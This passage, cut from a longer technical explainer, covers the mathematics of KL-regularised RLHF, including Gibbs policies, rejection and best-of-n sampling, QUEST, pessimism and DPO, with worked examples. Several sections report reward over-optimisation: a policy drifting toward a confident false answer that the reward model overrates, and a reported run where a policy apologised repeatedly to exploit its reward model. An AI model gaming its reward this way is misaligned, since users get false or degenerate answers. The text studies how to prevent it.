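where both sums run over all possible responses a, and the second is the KL divergence from π0. The Gibbs policy is

π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/η) / Z

where Z is the total of π0(a) · exp(r(a)/η) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well:

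1. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward: r(a) = η log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + η log Z.
2. Put this into J. The π0 terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = η log Z − η · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if π and π* are identical. So π* is the only policy that reaches the maximum, η log Z.

Suppose a user asks what an error message means, and the model has only three possible responses:

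| Response | π0 | Reward | Gibbs policy, η = 0.5 | Gibbs policy, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Partial | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.033 |
| Full | 0.05 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.967 |

For η = 0.5, the three weights are 0.70, 0.25 · e¹ = 0.68 and 0.05 · e² = 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives the probabilities in the table. The Gibbs policy scores J = 0.28. Staying at π0 would score 0.175, and always giving the full answer would score −0.50, because the penalty for moving so far from π0 exceeds the reward. At η = 0.1 the penalty is much smaller, and always giving the full answer scores 0.700, almost as much as the Gibbs policy's 0.704.

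*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. At the optimum, r(a) − η log(π(a)/π0(a)) must have the same value for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability to a response with a higher value would raise J. With η = 0.5, the value is 0.28 for all three responses. For example, the full answer has a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.72 for being about four times as likely as under π0.

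The Gibbs policy depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged, and the reward model's zero point can be arbitrary. At η = 0.1, if one response scores 0.5 more than another, the odds in its favour are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under π0. A response with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so as η falls, the policy approaches the best response that π0 can already produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the policy at each η achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence from π0.

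### Two meanings of "Gibbs"

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) first called their paper *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* and later renamed it *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The old title refers to the policy the method aims for, which is a Gibbs distribution. The term comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here a high reward corresponds to a low energy, and η corresponds to the temperature.

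None of the algorithms of Xiong and colleagues uses Gibbs sampling in the statistician's sense, which means redrawing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. Applied to text, that procedure would pick one token in a finished response and redraw it to fit the tokens on both sides.

The classical procedure would also work badly here, because changing a single word usually spoils a sentence. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation in *QUEST*, generating 25,000 variants with each of several methods, starting from one translation. Changing single tokens almost always lowered the quality score, even when the new token was chosen to fit the rest of the sentence. Rewriting everything after a random point improved the score about half the time.

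### Why the policy is hard to sample

Computing the weight π0(a) · exp(r(a)/η) of one finished response takes only one pass through each model. Z is hard to compute because it is the sum of the weights of all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

A language model avoids such sums by writing one token at a time, but the Gibbs policy gives no easy rule for the next token. Suppose the full answer is the only one of the three that begins with "First". π0 starts with that word 5% of the time, and at η = 0.1 the Gibbs policy must do so 96.7% of the time. To work this out before writing anything, a program would need to know how each opening is likely to end. In general, the correct probability of a token is proportional to

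π0(token) × average of exp(r/η) over all the ways π0 might finish the response

and the reward model scores only finished responses.

Xiong and colleagues assume in their theory that a learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly for any reward. In practice, developers either train a network to approximate it, as in the last step of InstructGPT, or draw responses from π0 and correct for the difference between π0 and the Gibbs policy. The correction uses the ratio of two responses' weights, so Z cancels.

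### Rejection sampling

The oldest way to make this correction is to draw responses from π0 and throw some away. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use it in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* to produce training data for language models. Let r_max be the highest reward that any response can get. The program draws a response from π0 and keeps it with probability

exp((r(a) − r_max)/η)

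A response with the highest reward always stays, and worse ones survive less often. For the three answers and η = 0.5, 1,000 draws give:

| Response | Draws | Chance of keeping each | Kept | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 700 | 13.5% | 95 | 40% |
| Partial | 250 | 36.8% | 92 | 39% |
| Full | 50 | 100% | 50 | 21% |

The shares in the last column match the Gibbs policy, although the program never computed Z.

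This method is exact, but it can discard almost all of its draws. Xiong and colleagues consider a case where the best response has a reward 1 higher than typical draws. At η = 0.1, the program then keeps a typical draw with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000. The overall rate depends on how rewards are distributed, not just on their average. In the three-answer example, the program keeps 5.2% of draws at η = 0.1 because π0 already gives the full answer one time in 20. The rate is close to one in 22,000 when nearly all draws score about 1 below the best, which is more likely with long responses, where the best may be extremely rare.

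Nobody knows r_max in advance, either, so Liu and colleagues draw 64 responses per prompt and use the highest reward among them. If the true acceptance rate is 1 in 22,000, exact rejection sampling would have only a 0.3% chance of keeping any of the 64. Their program always keeps the best one, because it uses that response's reward as r_max. With a small η, it therefore returns only the best of the 64, which is not a sample from the Gibbs policy. Liu and colleagues mostly used η = 0.5, which avoids the worst of this error. They also sampled candidates at a lower temperature and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the candidates did not come exactly from π0.

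### Rejection sampling in stages

Xiong and colleagues propose approaching the target gradually. With 11 stages, η falls from 1.1 to 0.55, then 0.37, and so on down to 0.1. Each stage keeps a response with probability exp((r(a) − r_max)/1.1), which is about 40% if a typical response's reward is 1 below r_max.

Filtering in stages saves draws because a new model is trained after each stage on the responses that the program kept. The next stage draws from this new model, which already produces good responses more often. Passing the same draws through all 11 filters without retraining would save nothing, because 40.3% to the 11th power is again 1 in 22,000.

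In a two-stage version of the example with three answers, the first stage lowers η to 0.2 and keeps 7.5% of the draws from π0. A model that learned perfectly from the kept draws would give the full answer 66% of the time. The second stage draws from that model, lowers η to 0.1 and keeps 69% of the draws. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2%, the same as in a single stage, but the program no longer has to repeat the first stage for every response.

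In the harder case, keeping 10,000 responses at each of 11 stages takes about 273,000 draws in total, while getting 10,000 responses in one stage would take 220 million. But the developers have to train a model after each stage, and these models won't match their targets perfectly. The rule for keeping responses corrects only for the change in η, so any training error carries over to later stages. Xiong and colleagues used three stages in their experiments.

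### Best-of-n

A much simpler method is to draw n responses from π0 and return the one with the highest reward. Many papers, including the LLaMA 2 report, also call this "rejection sampling", but it produces a different distribution.

Best-of-n has no η, so n determines how far the policy moves from π0. Researchers often calculate the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

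The true value can be much lower. In one of their examples, a model gives two answers equally often, one good and one bad. With a large n, the policy almost always gives the good answer, which is only twice as likely as before. Its KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows with n without limit. The formula is accurate if the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with long texts.

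When no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns a particular response if it is drawn at least once and nothing better is drawn. For the three answers and n = 4, it returns the vague answer only if all four draws are vague, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. All four draws are vague or partial with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81. Subtracting the case where all four are vague gives the partial answer a probability of 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57. The full answer has the remaining probability of 0.19.

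| Policy | Vague | Partial | Full | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gibbs policy, η = 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The Gibbs policy earns the same reward as best-of-n while staying closer to π0. The two policies differ because best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If the partial answer's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.99, best-of-4 would choose as before, but the Gibbs policy would give the partial answer more often. Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it is under π0. It needs about 66 draws to give the full answer as often as the Gibbs policy does at η = 0.1.

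In practice the loss is often small. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, and later theory showing that its trade-off between reward and KL divergence approaches the best possible one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets even closer by drawing n from a Poisson distribution. The KL divergence is then at most about 0.007 above the Gibbs policy's, with almost no extra computation. This method still uses only the order of the rewards, so the result cannot hold for every reward. It suits percentile-like rewards, where each response's score is its rank among the model's possible responses.

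Another version, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/η). It approaches the Gibbs policy as n grows, but with a small n it can only choose among the few responses it drew. Four draws include the full answer 19% of the time, so soft best-of-4 cannot return it more often than that, however small η is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reweights 8,192 responses per prompt in the same way to study the Gibbs policy. Drawing that many is practical in an experiment but not for every question a user asks. Even 8,192 draws would miss, about two times in three, a response that π0 writes once in 22,000 draws.

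### Revising one response

All the methods so far judge complete and independent draws, so a response that begins well and ends badly contributes nothing. A Markov chain method keeps one response and revises it repeatedly. In QUEST, the method that Faria and colleagues propose, one update works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current response and delete everything from there on.
2. Let π0 write a new ending.
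3. Score the new response with the reward model.
4. Accept the new response with probability exp((new reward − old reward)/η) × (old length/new length), or always if this exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old one.

Suppose η is 0.1 and a revision lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.4 while the length grows from 100 to 120 tokens. The chance of accepting it is e⁻¹ × 100/120, or 31%. A revision that raised the reward to 0.6 with the same increase in length would always be accepted.

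The chain deliberately accepts some worse responses. If it accepted only improvements, it would reach a high reward and stay there instead of visiting each response as often as the Gibbs policy requires. The acceptance rule does not include π0 because the new ending is already drawn from π0. It does include the lengths, because a longer response has more places to cut, which makes any particular cut less likely when going back.

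After enough updates, the chain visits each response with its probability under the Gibbs policy, but nobody knows in advance how many updates that takes. Faria and colleagues found that a low η led to many rejections and repeated responses. The method changes only the end of a text, so a chain can also get stuck on a good response, since most large changes would make it worse.

The QUEST experiments compared 128 successive updates per text with 128 independent draws from the model. QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety in six of eight settings. It generated about half as many tokens, since each update rewrites half a response on average, but it took six hours instead of one to process 2,000 texts on a single GPU. It was slower because the updates have to run one after another and a large scoring model has to evaluate each one. The main experiments left π0 out of the target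 distribution, so they show that such a chain can work but not how well it samples the RLHF policy.

### Growing several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo works on a group of unfinished responses, which makes it possible to drop a bad one before paying for the rest. It needs a way to estimate the final reward of a draft. One update has three steps:

1. Let π0 extend every draft by a sentence or so.
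2. Estimate each draft's final reward again, and give the draft a weight of exp((new estimate − old estimate)/η).
3. Draw a new group of the same size from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Good drafts may appear several times and bad ones may disappear.

Suppose η is 0.1 and four drafts each have an estimated reward of 0.5. After the next sentence, the estimates are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the weights are 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Each place in the new group goes to the last draft with probability 61% and to each of the first two with probability 8%.

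At the end, the real reward replaces the estimate, so the weights along a draft's path multiply to exp(r/η), up to a constant. This is the factor in the Gibbs policy, so the method is correct even with poor estimates, provided there are enough drafts. If there are only a few, a poor estimate can eliminate a draft that would have ended well, and the final group may all be copies of one early draft.

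*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes a simpler related method that keeps a single draft. At each reasoning step, the model draws several candidates, and the program picks one by soft best-of-n. The paper notes that there is no direct way to sample the ideal distribution over steps exactly, except when each step is a single token. Single tokens are the exception because a program can list all the possible ones, which it cannot do for sentences.

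### Sampling instead of training

All these methods can run when a user asks a question, without changing the language model, except the version of rejection sampling that trains a model at each stage. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) tests this approach with a Markov chain method called QAlign. QAlign did better than best-of-n and majority votes over independent responses. It also did better than models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, even when those models had the same amount of computation per question. A company can also use this kind of sampling when it has its own reward model but cannot retrain the closed model that writes the responses.

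Sampling must be repeated for every question, though. QUEST took about 11 seconds of GPU time per text, and best-of-64 needs 64 million responses to answer a million questions. The 11-stage example used 273,000 draws and 11 rounds of training, after which the model writes one response per question. Training therefore usually takes less computation for a popular assistant. Sampling makes more sense for a small number of difficult questions, or for trying out several values of η before training.

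Part of the benefit of extra sampling may not come from the reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) studies "sharpening", which raises the model's probabilities to a power and rescales them, so that likely responses become likelier. In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, sharpening at inference time could compete with reinforcement learning on a task reward. Sharpening helps only if the model's most likely responses tend to be right. Squaring the probabilities of the three answers, for example, would raise the vague one from 70% to 88%. But for models that are usually right, a fair test of a reward-based sampler should compare it with sharpening alone.

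### An exact sampler with a wrong reward

Even a perfect sampler reproduces only the policy that its reward defines, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes the Gibbs policy for the true reward from the one for the learned reward used in its place. In Liu and colleagues' work, the reward model picked the response that people preferred in 73% of comparisons between summaries and 70% of comparisons between assistant responses. Some of the disagreements are matters of taste, but others are mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

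A small change to the example shows the effect. Suppose π0 also gives a fourth answer once in 1,000 times, taking that probability from the vague one. It is long, confident and false, so its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1.5. Exact samples from the Gibbs policy for the learned reward then have these averages:

| η | Share of false answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
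| No change from π0 | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.37 | 0.25 |

As η falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls sharply. A more accurate sampler does not help here and may do harm. Best-of-4 rarely draws the false answer, so it would return it only 0.4% of the time and earn a true reward of 0.47, nearly twice what exact sampling earns at η = 0.1. A larger n makes drawing the false answer more likely, and best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time.

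Liu and colleagues advise a small η only when the reward model is accurate and robust, and in practice they choose η using validation data. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds a second setting, α, and raises the probabilities of π0 to that power to reduce such exploitation. In the example with η = 0.1, setting α = 2 would cut the share of false answers from 74% to 5%, because squaring makes a rare answer much rarer. Squaring would also make an excellent answer much rarer if π0 seldom gives it.

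## How does RLHF work without new human comparisons?

The false answer did so much harm in the last example because the reward model overrated it. Such errors are most likely where training pushes the policy. People compare responses π0 wrote, so the reward model learns most about the responses π0 writes often. Training then moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, including some π0 rarely writes. If π0 gives the false answer once in 1,000 times and each comparison shows two responses, only about one comparison in 500 includes it.

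### Reward over-optimisation

In that example, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found it in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Training pushed the policy to apologise repeatedly until the run collapsed.

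Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the responses it overrates most. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage:

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C · √L

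L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of responses it was trained on. C measures how far the policy has moved from those responses. It is the root mean square, over π0's responses, of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under π0. C is 1 when the policy is π0.

In the example with four answers, √L is only 0.05 because the reward model is wrong about one response in 1,000. The table shows what happens to this error as η falls.

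| Policy | C | Largest possible error (C · √L) | Actual overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Gibbs policy, η = 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gibbs policy, η = 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Gibbs policy, η = 0.1 | 23 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At η = 0.1 the bound is almost exact, because the policy moves almost entirely towards the one response the reward model scores incorrectly.

A change in the prompts can increase the error further. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in responses and one for the shift in prompts. If coding questions make up 10% of the prompts that people labelled but 50% of what users ask, the factor for prompts is 1.7. But developers can't calculate the bound directly for a real model, because calculating L requires the true rewards, which comparisons don't reveal.

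### Coverage

Coverage describes how well recorded data represent the responses of a good policy. When the data come from π0, a common measure is C*, the largest ratio π*(a)/π0(a) over all responses, where π* is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. A smaller C* means better coverage. At η = 0.1, π* gives the full answer 97% of the time and π0 gives it 5% of the time, so C* is 19. At η = 0.5, C* is about 4.

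This is called single-policy coverage because it concerns only the policy the learner is aiming for. All-policy coverage is the largest ratio for any policy the learner might consider. A policy that always gave the false answer would have a ratio of 1,000, so all-policy coverage is much worse here. A method that needs only single-policy coverage can therefore work with far less data.

### Pessimism and offline GSHF

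Pessimism lowers an estimated reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. The offline method of Xiong and colleagues, which they call Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF), has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model r to the recorded comparisons.
2. Estimate the uncertainty Γ(x, a) of each response's reward, and subtract a multiple of it: r̂(x, a) = r(x, a) − β · Γ(x, a).
3. Output the Gibbs policy for r̂.

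The effect is easiest to see when people give numerical scores to a handful of possible responses. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse this case and subtract a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. With one prompt, four answers and a 5% chance of failure, their penalty is 4.5/√N for an answer that people have scored N times. Suppose people have scored 2,000 of π0's responses, and that the learned reward is right for every answer except the false one. At η = 0.1, pessimism changes the policy as follows:

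| Response | Scores | Learned reward | Penalty | Pessimistic reward | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1,398 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0% | 1% |
| Partial | 500 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1% | 29% |
| Full | 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 25% | 70% |
| False | 2 | 1.5 | 3.19 | −1.69 | 74% | 0% |

The true reward rises from 0.25 to about 0.85, but it would reach 0.98 with the correct rewards. Part of the gap exists because the full answer is also fairly rare in the data, so the penalty pushes the policy towards the partial answer, which is more common there.

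### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Nobody can count how often each possible text appears in the data, so Xiong and colleagues describe every response by d features and assume the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty Γ(x, a) depends on which features differed between the responses in the recorded comparisons. If the features vary separately, the uncertainty about one of them is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in which the two responses differed in that feature. The uncertainty is roughly 0.01 for naming the cause of an error if 10,000 comparisons had one response that did and one that didn't, and roughly 0.5 for apologising if only four did.

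Let π̂ be the policy that GSHF returns and π any policy to compare it with, such as π*. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β · (average Γ over π's responses) − η · KL(π ‖ π̂)

Each factor has a separate meaning:

- J is the RLHF objective with the true reward, so the left side is how far π̂ falls short of π.
- β converts uncertainty about features into uncertainty about reward. It grows with √d, and also with the range of possible rewards. If the feature weights can have a total size of up to B, β is roughly proportional to 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which is 5 for B = 1 and 150 for B = 5. When one response is much better, nearly everybody chooses it, and their choices then reveal little about how much better it is.
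- The average of Γ measures coverage. If the comparisons vary the features that distinguish π from π0, it falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.
- The last term can only lower the bound. It comes from the KL penalty in J.

The average is over π's responses, not π̂'s. The data therefore have to cover a good policy but not every mistaken policy that training might produce. The proof shows why:

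1. The shortfall equals the average of (true reward − r̂) over π's responses, plus the average of (r̂ − true reward) over π̂'s responses, minus η · KL(π ‖ π̂).
2. The second average is the over-optimisation term, because it measures how much r̂ overrates the responses that π̂ picked for their high scores. Pessimism keeps r̂ below the true reward with high probability, so this term is at most 0.
3. In the first average, the learned reward may be too low by up to βΓ, and the penalty subtracts another βΓ. Together they give 2βΓ.

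Γ is measured relative to a reference point, usually the average features of π0's responses, because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. This allows a second version of the method, which penalises uncertainty about the policy's average features, so errors on different responses can cancel out. The bound for this version is 0 when π is π0, so the new policy is very likely at least as good as the old one, however poor the data are. This version is harder to implement because the penalty depends on the whole policy, whereas a pessimistic reward for each response can be used directly in a standard RLHF program.

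### How much pessimism saves

Xiong and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to reduce the shortfall to ε. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) improves this to 1/(ηε), still with only single-policy coverage. Reducing the shortfall from 0.05 to 0.005 then takes 10 times as much data instead of 100 times. The improvement is possible because J is flat near its maximum. For example, at η = 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 lowers J by at most 0.01²/0.1 = 0.001. The paper also proves that on some problems, the amount of data any method needs grows in proportion to C*.

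Ji and colleagues derived nearly exact rates for learning from numerical scores. The faster rate applies roughly when ε is below η, and the slower rate of 1/ε² applies otherwise. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the faster rate to a penalty on the KL divergence in the other direction, again using pessimism.

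Pessimism may be unnecessary if η is large. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a fast rate for using the fitted reward without pessimism, but the bound contains a factor of e^(1/η) for rewards between 0 and 1. This factor is 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 0.1. It is the largest value C* can take, so pessimism in effect replaces the worst possible coverage in the bound with the actual coverage, which was 19 in the example.

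Another option is to replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that the fast rate then needs neither pessimism nor good coverage. The χ² penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalizes rare responses heavily. For the policy that gives the false answer 74% of the time, the KL penalty at η = 0.1 is 0.53, while the χ² penalty is about 27. But changing the penalty also changes the target, and the new optimum can stay much closer to π0. The supporting experiments used small artificial problems and images of digits, not language models.

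All these results treat a response as a single action. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies tasks with several steps and random outcomes, such as those of a coding agent whose commands may fail. It shows that using the estimates without pessimism can lose a constant fraction of the possible reward when η is small and the data contain many actions that π0 rarely tried. If 1,000 bad actions each succeed 10% of the time and each appears once in the data, about 100 of them will appear to always succeed. Liu's pessimistic method avoids this failure, but its best guarantee requires η to be at least 1.4H, where H is the number of steps. For a 50-step task, that is 70, far above the 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues use.

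### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because the Gibbs formula, solved for the reward, gives r(a) = η log(π(a)/π0(a)) + η log Z. Every policy that can produce the same responses as π0 is therefore the Gibbs policy for some reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Z is the same for both responses and cancels. If people preferred response a₁ to a₂, the loss is

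−log σ(η log(π(a₁)/π0(a₁)) − η log(π(a₂)/π0(a₂)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training starts from π0, where the loss is 0.69. If π makes the preferred response twice as likely as before and the other half as likely, the loss at η = 0.1 falls to 0.63.

DPO has its own coverage problem, because the loss depends only on responses in the recorded pairs. Suppose every pair compares the vague answer with the partial one. Even unlimited data would then determine only the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives the false answer 90% of the time and splits the rest between the vague and partial answers in the right ratio has the same loss as a sensible policy. In practice, training starts from π0 and changes the model gradually, which makes this outcome less likely, but the loss does not rule it out.

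Xiong and colleagues add pessimism to DPO as a margin:

−log σ(η log(π(a₁)/π0(a₁)) − η log(π(a₂)/π0(a₂)) + Γ(a₁) − Γ(a₂))

Their paper omits the leading minus sign from this loss. Minimising the printed version would train the policy to predict people's choices wrongly, but their proof correctly maximises it.

Suppose people's choices imply a reward gap of 1 in favour of a₁. At η = 0.1, ordinary DPO fits this gap by multiplying the odds of a₁ over a₂ by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the uncertainty terms are 0.5 for a₁ and 0.1 for a₂, the margin accounts for 0.4 of the gap, and the odds grow only by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The policy therefore moves less towards a response whose quality is uncertain.

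### Estimating uncertainty with ensembles

Neither form of pessimism works without an estimate of Γ, and Xiong and colleagues describe this as an open problem for neural networks. A common substitute is to train five reward models on the same comparisons and use

average of the five scores − w · variance of the five scores

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. If the models score a response at 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, the average is 1.0 and the variance 0.4, so with w = 1 the response gets 0.6. Earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite found that this substantially reduced over-optimisation in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

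This ensemble, like the ones that decide when a robot asks for help, does not detect mistakes that all its members share. If the annotators happened to prefer responses with apologies, each model may score an apology at about 1.5, and because the scores agree, the penalty is close to 0.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Instead of distrusting the reward model on unfamiliar responses, developers can retrain it to be more accurate there. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to recorded comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

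(π(a₁) · π(a₂)) / (π0(a₁) · π0(a₂))

For the Gibbs policy at η = 0.5, a comparison of the partial and full answers gets a weight of 6.6, and a comparison of two vague answers gets 0.33. ALICE applies the same idea to demonstrations. Weighting helps when the reward model cannot fit people's preferences everywhere. More comparisons from π0 would not fix this, because the model would still fit π0's responses best.

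In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model was used instead of human annotators, both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. Summaries from the reweighting method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning (PPO) and 43.7% for DPO.

Reweighting was probably not the main reason for the gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead of π0. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The weights were also almost equal. Probability ratios vary enormously for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

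### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labels, here the reward model's judgements of new responses, can train the policy in several ways:

| Method | New responses | Use of the reward model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward | From the policy as it changes | Scores each response | Reinforcement learning |
| RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) | Several per prompt from the latest model | Picks the best ones | Fine-tuning on the best ones, then repeating |
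| RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) | Many per prompt from the starting model | Selects responses that approximate the Gibbs policy, then labels pairs | DPO |
| Multi-step RSO | As in RSO, but from a newly trained model at each stage | As in RSO, with η falling at each stage | DPO at each stage |

RSO uses the rejection sampler of Liu, Zhao and colleagues, and multi-step RSO uses its staged version. According to a review of earlier experiments by Xiong and colleagues, PPO and RAFT beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and RSO beat DPO.

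Pseudo-labels help even though the reward model learned people's preferences only from the recorded comparisons, which DPO could have used directly. Xiong and colleagues suggest that judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model generalises better than a policy from the same data. Suppose the comparisons show only that people prefer partial answers to vague ones. A reward model may learn from them that people like responses that name the cause of the error, and so score the full answer higher still. RSO can then give DPO a pair containing the full answer, which did not appear in the original comparisons.

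Pseudo-labels also let RSO train on pairs from a distribution closer to the target policy than π0, which produced the recorded pairs. Imperfect labels can still be useful, since people's own choices are inconsistent too. A consistent error is more harmful than random ones, because the reward model will repeat it in every new label.

This may be why pseudo-labels are less useful for retraining the reward model itself. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of such a method, and it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. With the summarising model above, for example, it won 57.1% of the time, while PPO won 62.9%.

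### AI annotators

A separate language model can compare responses in place of people. It has knowledge from its own training that a reward model trained only on the recorded comparisons lacks. It can use this knowledge to correct mistakes in those comparisons, but it can also introduce its own biases, such as a preference for long answers.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summarising test with GPT-4.1 nano as both annotator and judge. The starting model won 30.1% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, PPO 57.0% and their method 70.4%. So training on an AI annotator's choices produced summaries that the same annotator preferred, but the test did not measure whether people would prefer them too.

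### Old comparisons against new ones

Xiong and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with new comparisons in one experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to be a helpful assistant, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 77,000 pairs of responses, and the offline methods trained on all of them. A hybrid method started with 25,000 comparisons and received 52,000 new ones on responses from later versions of the policy and from π0, for the same total.

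The gold model also scored the results relative to the starting policy. GPT-4 separately compared each method with DPO on 100 prompts, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on a different set of prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
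| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid with new comparisons | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

Multi-step RSO scored 0.44 points higher than DPO on gold reward without any new comparisons, which is about 85% of the hybrid's 0.52-point gain. Its responses were almost the same length as DPO's on average (240 against 241), so length does not explain the improvement.

GPT-4's judgements are less favourable to pseudo-labels, giving multi-step RSO just under half of the hybrid's gain. With only 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true share could be quite different. For the other set of prompts, the paper's GPT-4 results for the hybrid are inconsistent. One table gives it a score of 0.59, close to multi-step RSO's 0.60. Another lists 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties, which works out at 0.52. These counts match RSO's exactly, so they are probably a copying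 error.

The experiment did not test pessimism, since none of the methods subtracted an uncertainty term. It also replaced human annotators with a model that always applies the same standard, which probably makes its preferences easier to learn than those of a group of people. Xiong and colleagues prefer new human comparisons to pseudo-labels when people are available to make them, because a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from π0.

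## What do new human comparisons add to RLHF?

New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors on responses that training has made more likely. In the example with four answers, the reward model scored the false answer at 1.5 instead of 0, and at η = 0.1 the Gibbs policy gave that answer 74% of the time. If people now judge 100 pairs, each with one response from this policy and one from π0, about 74 pairs will include the false answer. If both responses came from π0, it would take about 37,000 comparisons to get that many.

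In about 52 of the 74 pairs, the other response is the vague answer. The reward model predicts that people will choose the false answer in 42 of these, but they choose it in about 26, because the false answer's true reward is no higher than the vague answer's. Refitting the reward model to these choices lowers the false answer's score, and the next policy mostly gives the full answer. This only works if people notice that the answer is false. If its length and confidence convince them, the new comparisons will repeat the reward model's error.

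### A main policy and a second policy

The online version of GSHF, the method of Xiong and colleagues, works in rounds:

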